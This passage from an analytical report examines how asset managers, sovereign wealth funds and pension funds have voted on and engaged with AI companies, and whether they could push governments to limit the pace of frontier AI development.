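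Joint lobbying is the most useful of the safe actions, because a legal speed limit would bind every developer in the country, including those whose founders can outvote all other shareholders. Shareholder votes may become less useful, because the SEC wants to scrap the rule that lets shareholders formally petition companies, according to SEJ's *SEC Move Would Hinder Shareholders Pushing Companies on Climate Action* (2026). Companies can feel pressure to take even advisory proposals seriously (Attanayake, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, 2026). Without the rule, a cautious manager willing to support someone else's proposal on AI safety might find none on the ballot.

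## What large asset managers have done about systemic harm and AI

American fund managers pressed companies about climate change for years before the lawsuits and investigations began. Their record shows how diversified owners respond to systemic harm when the law allows them to act.

### Emissions at companies the big managers own

*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a listed company's emissions fell after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street came to own more of it. The study followed companies in 24 developed countries from 2005 to 2018, controlling for each company's size, profitability and debt, and for trends that affected every company.

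Among companies in the MSCI World index, which covers the larger firms in those countries, a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the three managers' combined stake was associated with about 2% lower emissions. The link appeared only where they owned more than 3% or 4% of the company, and there was no such link among smaller companies. For comparison, a UN-commissioned study cited in the paper found that world emissions would have to fall by about 5% every year until 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

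Fund ownership and lower pollution could be linked even if funds have no influence on companies. A company that modernizes its factories, for example, may both attract investors and pollute less. To address this, the researchers used a quirk of the Russell stock indices. Every year, the 1,000 largest American companies go into one index and the next 2,000 into another. A company that just misses the first becomes one of the largest in the second, so funds that track the second have to buy much more of it. Chance largely decides which index a company near the boundary joins.

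Being placed in the second index raised the three managers' combined stake by almost one percentage point, and each extra point was associated with about 7% lower emissions. This is better evidence of influence, because luck rather than good management changed the ownership. But the effect per point is several times as large as in the main analysis. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that mid-sized companies may be less able to risk upsetting a large investor, and they accept that estimation error could explain part of the difference. They call the evidence suggestive and say it does not establish cause. The data supplier also estimated some of the emissions figures, because many companies do not publish their own.

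Ormazabal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dyck, Lins, Roth and Wagner, which found that companies with more institutional ownership had better environmental scores. This is less direct evidence about pollution, because a company can improve its score by publishing more about itself.

The timing of the emissions result does not fit portfolio primacy very well. The link was significant only in the last years of the sample, after the 2015 Paris Agreement. The three managers owned broad portfolios before then, so they already had whatever financial reason those portfolios gave them, but public demand for action had grown. Ormazabal and colleagues think the managers may have wanted to keep clients who cared about the climate. That would explain the timing better and is closer to what Hart and Zingales describe.

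### The retreat from environmental proposals

If clients and public opinion led the managers to support environmental and social proposals, the managers could also withdraw that support. BlackRock reports supporting 47% of these proposals in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the 2024 US proxy season.

Other investors also became less willing to support environmental and social proposals. Excluding proposals from conservative groups, average support fell from 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025, according to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review*. It was 15.2% in the first half of 2026, according to Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in either year. Activists also filed fewer environmental and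 social proposals, with Westcott counting 331 by the middle of 2026, compared with 489 in 2025. The total would have fallen further if conservative groups had not filed more.

Managers who changed their votes have often said that the proposals became too prescriptive. This is probably part of the explanation, since Westcott thinks milder wording helped stop the decline in 2026. But it doesn't easily explain how quickly support fell at ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Again excluding conservative proposals, ISS backed 72% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, 55% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The proposals are unlikely to have become that much more prescriptive in a single year, but the political climate in Washington changed sharply.

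Index funds owned much the same companies throughout, and climate change did not become less harmful to them, so a manager who voted according to the portfolio calculation would have had little reason to start voting differently. The calculation may still have mattered to managers, but other pressures were strong enough to override it within a few years.

### What shareholders have asked AI companies to do

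Majority Action, a group that campaigns for shareholders to hold companies responsible for systemic harm, counted 18 AI-related proposals that came to a vote in the 2025 season. Eight received more than 20% "independent support", and five of those received more than 30% (*AI Stewardship in Motion*, 2026).

Independent support usually means support among shareholders other than founders and other insiders. It differs greatly from overall support at companies whose founders can outvote everyone else. At the 2026 meetings, founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If the founders opposed a proposal and every shareholder voted, 10% support overall would mean 21% support among Alphabet's other shareholders and 26% among Meta's.

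The overall results for 2026 look poor. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% support, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, the other main firm that advises investors on voting. The table gives some of the 2026 results, with the last column calculated as in the example above.

| Request | Company | Support from all votes | Estimated support outside the founders |
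| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on the risks of using data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on the risks of using data improperly in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Explain how data centres affect climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | Slightly above 18% |
| Explain how data centres affect climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Explain how data centres affect climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
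| Address AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The estimates would be somewhat higher if some outside shareholders did not vote, but even allowing for this, no request in the table came close to winning a majority of them. Outside shareholders were much more willing to oppose management on voting rights than on AI. Glass Lewis reports that most independent shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta wanted to abolish the shares with extra votes.

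The most popular AI request among outside shareholders came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center. It concerned the use of external data to train and run AI systems, and ISS supported it. Other proposals in 2026 dealt with surveillance, water use and automation's effect on workers. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) gives a similar list.

None of the proposals described in these reviews concerned catastrophic risk or the pace of development. Shareholders did not vote on whether a developer should finish its safety tests before a release, or explain what would make it stop training a model. We therefore cannot infer from the votes how many investors would accept lower profits for a smaller chance of disaster. Most of the proposals were requests for reports, which cost little, and they still lost heavily.

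### How the largest managers appear to have voted

American funds have to disclose their votes, but neither Glass Lewis nor Westcott breaks the AI results down by manager. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a sixth of Exxon in Tallarita's study, and they own comparable stakes in most large American companies. If all three had supported the audit committee proposal at Alphabet, it would have received at least a sixth of the votes not held by the founders. It received about 8%, so the three probably did not all support it. The 26% vote for the data proposals doesn't show whether any of the three supported them.

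Large asset managers' published policies contain little about AI. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mentioned it in their voting policies, and it called the biggest of them "noticeably silent". Majority Action wants investors to do more, so it has a reason to stress the silence, but readers can check its finding against the published policies.

Amazon is a better test of whether investors are willing to act, because no founder controls the vote there. The company left seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI, after the SEC stopped reviewing most such decisions. The union-backed SOC Investment Group urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible. Westcott's account indicates that these directors still received at least 90% support. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had cast all their votes against the directors,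 support would have been well below that level.

Some investors did change what companies do with AI in 2026, but they pushed them to use more of it. Westcott reports that the hedge fund Starboard Value pressed TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster and cut costs, and won four of the ten seats on its board. Irenic Capital made similar demands of Snap, which then announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Snap may have planned the cuts anyway, and both companies use AI rather than build the most capable models. Hedge funds can afford campaigns that index managers avoid because they hold concentrated stakes and keep much of the gain from a higher share price.

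### Coalitions and private meetings

Votes show only part of what investors do. Westcott reports that campaigners have been moving from filing proposals towards private talks with companies. As You Sow, a campaign group, attributes the fall in filings to a change in SEC guidance and growing polarization.

The main investor coalition on AI, whose leaders include the European managers Amundi and Candriam, has been meeting with large technology companies since 2022. According to Majority Action, the coalition asks companies to publish ethical principles, show how they apply them, put somebody in charge of oversight, and assess how their systems affect human rights. In October 2026, investors with more than $11 trillion published a statement of similar expectations. But *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) points out that they took no position in it on questions that divide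 investors, such as who should pay when AI displaces workers.

Caldecott, who works on sustainable finance at Oxford, thinks few investors have decided what they believe about AI. His research group lists fifteen questions for them, including whether to slow progress at the frontier and whether developers should submit to independent audits. An investor who has not decided whether to slow progress can ask a developer to have a policy on dangerous models, but cannot easily say what the policy should require.

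Some asset managers also focus on companies other than those building the most dangerous AI systems. According to Majority Action, Federated Hermes concentrates on companies that make AI applications, because it thinks they will decide how most people use AI and because it gets better access to executives at smaller firms. Both are sensible reasons, but meeting with an application company will not slow the developer whose model it uses.

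*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most direct attempt to find out what investors could do. The researchers held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and conducted 60 interviews, asking what investors could aim for, how they could achieve it and what support they would need. Most participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. When the study appeared in April 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so these teams had no shareholder votes at two of the leading developers.

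A lack of information also holds investors back. Investors have no common set of indicators for judging AI companies and struggle to tell good risk management from promises, according to *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a June meeting of an international expert group. Basic disclosure is also incomplete. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half of the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, disclose that their board oversees AI. Fewer than a third disclose both board oversight and a formal AI policy.

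Better indicators would help investors compare developers, but investors don't need them to ask governments to limit the pace of AI development. Joint lobbying is also among the legally safest actions investors can take. Yet PRI found the investor voice "largely absent" from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Why managers do so little

Gordon's point about low fees applies to the gains from stewardship as well as to losses. Suppose a manager runs $5 trillion and charges 0.05% a year. It spends $20 million on a campaign for safer AI, and the campaign raises the value of its clients' portfolios by 0.1%, or $5 billion. The clients gain 250 times what the campaign cost, but the manager's fees rise by only $2.5 million a year, so it needs eight years to recover the $20 million.

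Competition makes the problem worse, because each manager does best if another one pays for the campaign. A rival's fund that tracks the same index gains the same 0.1% without spending anything, so the first manager cannot advertise better returns. If it raises its fee to pay for the campaign, clients can move to the rival.

Ormazabal and colleagues are less pessimistic. They note that even a tiny fee on trillions of dollars gives a manager some incentive, and that an issue common to many companies costs less to study than each company's strategy. They also cite a 2017 Morningstar report which found that the leading active managers had even smaller stewardship teams than the index managers.

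Small teams limit how many companies a manager can meet, but this is a weak excuse in the case of AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. BlackRock met with 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019, 9% of those it owned. A team with that capacity has time to study seven AI developers closely. It might need to hire people who understand AI safety, but that would cost far less than the campaign in the example.

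Client relations probably matter more. A large manager wants business from Republican state treasurers who dislike environmental campaigns and from European pension funds that expect them. It also sells retirement plans to companies whose shares it votes, as BlackRock did at American Airlines, so a vote against a company's directors could offend a customer. Saying little is often the easiest way to keep these clients. After the Texas lawsuit and Vanguard's settlement, speaking up also carries legal risk.

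Many investors also expect to profit from AI. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions with more than $17 trillion, in which 96% were actively investing in AI and 75% expected it to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" within a decade. A manager that shares that view may think slower AI development would cost clients more than it saved them. Its silence would then be consistent with portfolio primacy. Unless a manager publishes its view on AI risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it has made this calculation or avoided it.

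### What would show that stewardship works

Researchers could not repeat the Russell study for AI, because there are too few leading developers for a statistical test to distinguish influence from coincidence. They would have to trace individual decisions instead.

BlackRock's dealings with ExxonMobil provide a model. Exxon had a policy that stopped directors from discussing climate strategy with shareholders. In 2017 BlackRock voted against two directors in protest, and Exxon soon then allowed the meetings and reconsidered its opposition to disclosing climate risks, according to Ormazabal and colleagues, who draw on Condon's work. This changed what Exxon disclosed and whom its directors met, but not how much oil it produced.

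For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would start with investors asking for something specific that the company had already refused, such as outside testing before each major release. The developer would then have to agree to it at some cost, while similar developers that faced no such pressure did not. Records from the time would need to show that the board acted because of its shareholders. Otherwise a new law, a recent accident or pressure from employees could explain the decision just as well.

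*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could influence the pace of frontier AI, suggests that developers publish a register of their decisions. If the register gave the reasons for delaying or releasing each model, investors could check whether their requests had any effect. They would also need to know how the developer used its models internally, because it could postpone a public release to satisfy its shareholders and still use the model to build the next one.

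## Sovereign wealth and public pension funds as long-term owners

Asset managers stay quiet about AI partly because clients who disagree with them can take their money elsewhere. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, and public pension funds worry less about this. They own their assets on behalf of the public, can set their own voting policies, and often expect to hold shares for decades.

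Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign fund, is about as close to a universal owner as any investor. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and holds shares in 7,201 companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. In 2024 it owned 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level* (2024). Norges Bank, the central bank, warned the finance ministry in its letter *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) that the fund is too big to sell much of its holdings quickly in a crisis.

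### What a 50-year promise changes

Suppose a pension fund owes its members $10 billion a year for the next 50 years. If its shares return 3% a year, it needs about $257 billion today, and it has that amount. The table compares how two setbacks would affect this fund and a saver who plans to withdraw everything in two years.

| Setback | Saver who withdraws in two years | Fund that owes pensions for 50 years |
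| --- | --- | --- |
| Share prices fall by 35% and recover fully just after two years | Loses 35% | Runs out of money in the 46th year |
| Returns fall from 3% to 2% a year for good | Loses about 2% | Runs out of money in the 37th year |

Lasting damage to the economy should concern a fund more than a crash, which is the main danger for a saver. A fund that has promised someone a pension in 2070 still has to pay it, even if a high discount rate makes distant losses look small.

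Liabilities can also distort the calculation. If a pandemic killed 5% of a fund's members at random, left the fund owing nothing to their families and cut its assets by 4%, the fund would have slightly more assets relative to the pensions it still owed, and a trustee who looked only at that ratio would record an improvement.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global owes no fixed pensions, despite its name. It pays for a quarter of the state budget, and its beneficiaries are all Norwegians, including those not yet born. The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, pointed out in *The Finance Speech* (Tangen, 2026) that in a long crisis the state could lose tax revenue and have to spend more on benefits just as the fund shrank. A government therefore bears losses outside its portfolio, which gives it a stronger financial reason than an ordinary investor has to prevent a disaster. But the fund's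 managers have a narrower task, and Tangen described his job as earning as much money as possible.

### How Norway's fund votes on AI

*Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, told companies in August 2023 what the fund expects of them on AI. The fund holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use the technology. It wants outsiders to verify and regularly audit AI systems, and it wants extra controls on any system that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society. Those controls could cover a frontier model, though the document names misinformation, privacy and discrimination as its main concerns and does not discuss how fast companies should develop AI.

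The fund publishes its votes, so we can compare them with these expectations.

| Company and date | Request | Fund's vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, May 2026 | Give every share one vote | For |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on how AI chatbots affect data protection | For |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on the risks of using external data to develop AI | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on how data centres affect climate commitments | Against |
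| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on the risks of government use of its cloud and AI | For |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Examine effects on human rights | For |
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Assess its human rights checks | Against |

The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta. All ten failed, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). The fund also voted to re-elect Zuckerberg, though it wanted to abolish his extra votes. At Alphabet, it backed a campaign by more than 40 members who together owned about 0.05% of the company. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the campaigners did not expect to win but thought the fund's support would put pressure on management. The fund was less critical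 of Microsoft, in which it held $50 billion of shares. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway: Sovereign wealth fund backs Microsoft over Israel human rights concerns*, reported that it sided with management.

These votes show that Norges Bank Investment Management, a large owner, reads each proposal and will oppose management. But it says it will not support proposals that "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods". A request for a developer to publish its safety tests could meet that standard, but a request to postpone a model would probably fail it. The fund has also become more selective, supporting 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE.

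### Fear of a crash and fear of harm

Norway's fund has studied one AI risk in detail, a collapse in the price of AI shares. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* includes an "AI correction" in which heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity. In this scenario, shares fall by 53%, bonds gain 10%, and the fund loses 35%, or about 7.4 trillion kroner. In the previous year's version, the fund lost 18%. The loss has grown partly because a few AI-related companies now make up more of the market.

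In this scenario AI disappoints investors but harms nobody directly. A cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, by contrast, could happen when the technology works extremely well. The fund has modelled damage to the wider economy in another scenario, where extreme weather destroys crops in two major farming regions and the fund loses 20%. It could build a similar scenario for an AI-enabled attack on banks or power grids, but the four it published for 2025 do not include one.

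The fund is least likely to estimate its losses from the most severe dangers, because it chooses scenarios by probability as well as severity and leaves out some catastrophes that it considers very unlikely. In his speech, Tangen said that nuclear war or biological terrorism would make the fund worthless to Norwegians, who would then have "entirely different concerns". He then discussed a depression in which the fund's shares would lose at least 80% of their value. This approach is reasonable for a country planning its budget, but it means that the people who know most about the fund's risks spend little time on the dangers that could end it.

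The two fears can also lead to opposite requests. An investor can limit its losses from a crash by owning fewer AI shares, but to reduce harm it has to change what developers do. If a slowdown in AI development reduced developers' expected profits, it could cause a smaller version of the fund's own crash scenario. An owner that worries mainly about its AI shares may therefore be reluctant to ask for a slowdown.

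The fund has little room to reduce its exposure. Tangen told IPE that it lacks the "risk budget", its permitted deviation from the index, to move away from AI shares. Norges Bank considered limiting how much of any company, sector or market the index could hold, but advised against it and concluded that the fund must accept the concentration. Because the fund cannot easily sell or hedge these holdings, it has more reason than most owners to care how AI companies behave.

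### Pension funds in Britain, Japan and the United States

Railpen, which manages £34 billion for more than 350,000 members of British railway pension schemes, applies the theory to AI most explicitly. *Achieving effective AI governance*, which Railpen wrote with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, describes the fund as a universal owner with a duty to act on risks that could affect the economy "for decades into the future". But the document concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because the long-term ones are "virtually unknown", so its focus doesn't match Railpen's reason for acting. Several of its examples are also losses to individual companies, such as the 9% one-day fall in Google's shares after its chatbot made a factual error and OpenAI's €15 million fine over personal data.

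Railpen will consider voting against the responsible director where there is evidence of "egregious social impact" from AI and inadequate governance, according to its voting policy as quoted by Majority Action. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System may also vote against directors over AI, but only if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. If criminals used a developer's model to attack hospitals without hurting the developer's share price, Railpen's policy could apply but San Francisco's would not. Both policies apply only after harm has occurred, so they are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

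Larger American public funds have done less with their votes. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest mentions AI in its voting policy. Some do ask in private about real harms to the public that they can already see. In 2025 the California State Teachers' Retirement System met executives at 18 companies to discuss AI's effect on workers in industries such as retail and healthcare. It also spoke to regulators and utilities about data centres' demand for power, which was delaying the closure of coal plants. Connecticut's state pension fund also asks companies about jobs.

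Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the world's largest pension funds, also describes itself as a universal owner. It relies on outside managers to vote its shares, so its influence over AI developers depends on what it asks of those managers and whether they do it. It has paid some index managers more to do extra stewardship. Without such payments, their low fees leave them little reason to spend money on campaigns. The fund could use the same arrangement to pay for expertise on AI safety.

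### State funds as investors in AI developers

Other funds have invested in AI more actively, by buying shares directly from developers. The table lists investments that the funds have disclosed or news outlets have reported.

| Fund | Developer | When it invested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025; led the February 2026 round with the investment firm Coatue; co-led the May 2026 round |
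| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | February and May 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI and xAI | By June 2026 |
| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Anthropic | By 2026 |

GIC (2026) announced its own investments. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* gives the dates of Qatar's investments, and The National's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public after $965bn valuation* (2026) gives the dates of MGX's. Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026) is the source for the investments in OpenAI and xAI. Caproasia lists Ontario as an investor but gives no date or amount.

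These stakes give the funds little formal power. Varghese (2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*) put MGX's profit on Anthropic at $20 billion. Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading (CNA, 2026, *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*), so MGX probably owns at least 1.1% of it. A stake of that size cannot change who controls Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

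A fund has more leverage before it buys, when the developer needs its money. It could, for example, make its investment conditional on outside testing. But Anthropic's May 2026 round attracted dozens of investors, and a fund that insisted on slower releases might have lost its place to another investor. These investors did accept the trust's power over Anthropic's board, so they evidently did not require a guarantee that the company would always put profit first.

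A direct stake in an AI developer can nevertheless weaken a fund's financial reason to favor restraint. Suppose a state fund owns 1% of a developer and 0.3% of every other listed company. A hasty release that gained the developer $10 billion and cost the others $15 billion would leave this fund $55 million better off, though a fund with the same percentage stake in every company would lose money. The other companies would have to lose more than $33 billion before the state fund had a financial reason to object.

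MGX's position is more complicated, because it has backed rival developers and the data centres that supply their computing power. An owner of several rivals has less reason to care which of them wins, and in Gan's model that favours a slower race. But MGX's data centres earn more when developers use more computing power, so a slowdown could hurt nearly everything it owns. New investment can also pay for both safety and speed. Zawya reported that Anthropic's May round would fund safety research and additional computing power.

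States also have aims beyond investment returns, such as advanced chips, access to the best models, and good relations with Washington. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Anthropic's listing came as a delegation from the United Arab Emirates was trying to deepen its ties with American companies. A government in that position may hesitate to criticise the companies it invests in, so that it stays welcome as an investor. Strategic aims can also favour caution. Singapore is a crowded city and trading hub that would suffer badly in a pandemic, so its government has reasons beyond GIC's returns to ask how a developer stops people from using its models to make pathogens.

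### What holds these funds back

The rules that make sovereign funds acceptable abroad also limit their influence. Norway's fund may not own more than 10% of a company's votes, and in practice it owns far less. It held 1.22% of the shares and 0.89% of the votes in the software company Palantir, according to ThePrint, while the founders controlled the board. The fund's mandate also largely confines it to listed companies, so unlike Singapore's GIC, it could not buy a stake in Anthropic early and bargain over the terms.

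Politics is a larger problem for a state investor than for BlackRock. Norges Bank's letter cites warnings that foreign governments could tax the fund more heavily, freeze its assets or even confiscate them, so the bank wants other countries to see that the fund's objective is financial. If the fund campaigned for American AI developers to slow down, officials in Washington might treat this as a foreign government interfering with a strategic industry. The fund also faces pressure at home, where Norway is revising the fund's ethical rules after a dispute over investments in Israel. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, has described its work as focusing on what is "financially material".

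These funds also serve particular groups of people. Railpen's purpose is to secure its members' future, and the Norwegian fund's is to build wealth for Norwegians. Neither has been asked to protect everyone an AI disaster might kill. A long horizon leads them to count more harms, but they still have to justify their actions by what their own beneficiaries gain.

### Asking governments for common rules

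Despite these limits, a fund can support regulation, which would also cover private companies it does not own. The fund would not have to show that a developer benefits from losing its lead, because the rules would apply to the developer's competitors too.

Writing for Norway's fund, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that the fund would benefit from "comprehensive and cohesive regulation of AI" because it is a long-term and diversified investor. They want clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for damage, and they note that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body. They also ask AI developers to engage constructively with regulators, which gives the fund a basis for objecting when a company it holds shares in lobbies against safety rules. Railpen recommends that investors consider policy advocacy and criticizes the 2025 Paris AI summit for putting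 deregulation and innovation ahead of safety.

Neither fund asks for a limit on the pace of development. Clear liability could still slow a reckless developer by making it pay for more of the harm it causes, as far as it can afford to. An international body with access to developers' models could also give governments the information they would need to set such a limit later.

Sovereign funds have an unusual advantage as advocates, because the governments they might persuade already depend on them. Norges Bank has a duty to advise Norway's finance ministry, which sets the mandate for the country's sovereign fund. The bank could start by adding a harmful AI event to the fund's stress tests. If the loss matched that in the extreme weather scenario, the fund would lose about 4.3 trillion kroner, and Norway's rule of spending no more than 3% of the fund a year would reduce the amount the government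 could spend by about 128 billion kroner a year. That estimate would leave out the deaths and most of the damage outside the portfolio, but a finance minister could use it in the next budget and in negotiations over an international agreement.

Funds from several countries could make the same case to their own governments. DW reports that sovereign funds manage more than $15 trillion, so a developer or a minister would have reason to listen. But the funds' governments would not all want the same rules. A state that has invested heavily in data centres may oppose a slowdown that Norway could accept. The most important developers are also in the United States and China, where foreign funds have no vote on the law. Pressure from these funds would therefore help most if American or Chinese leaders were already considering a limit and wanted to know whether other countries would support it.
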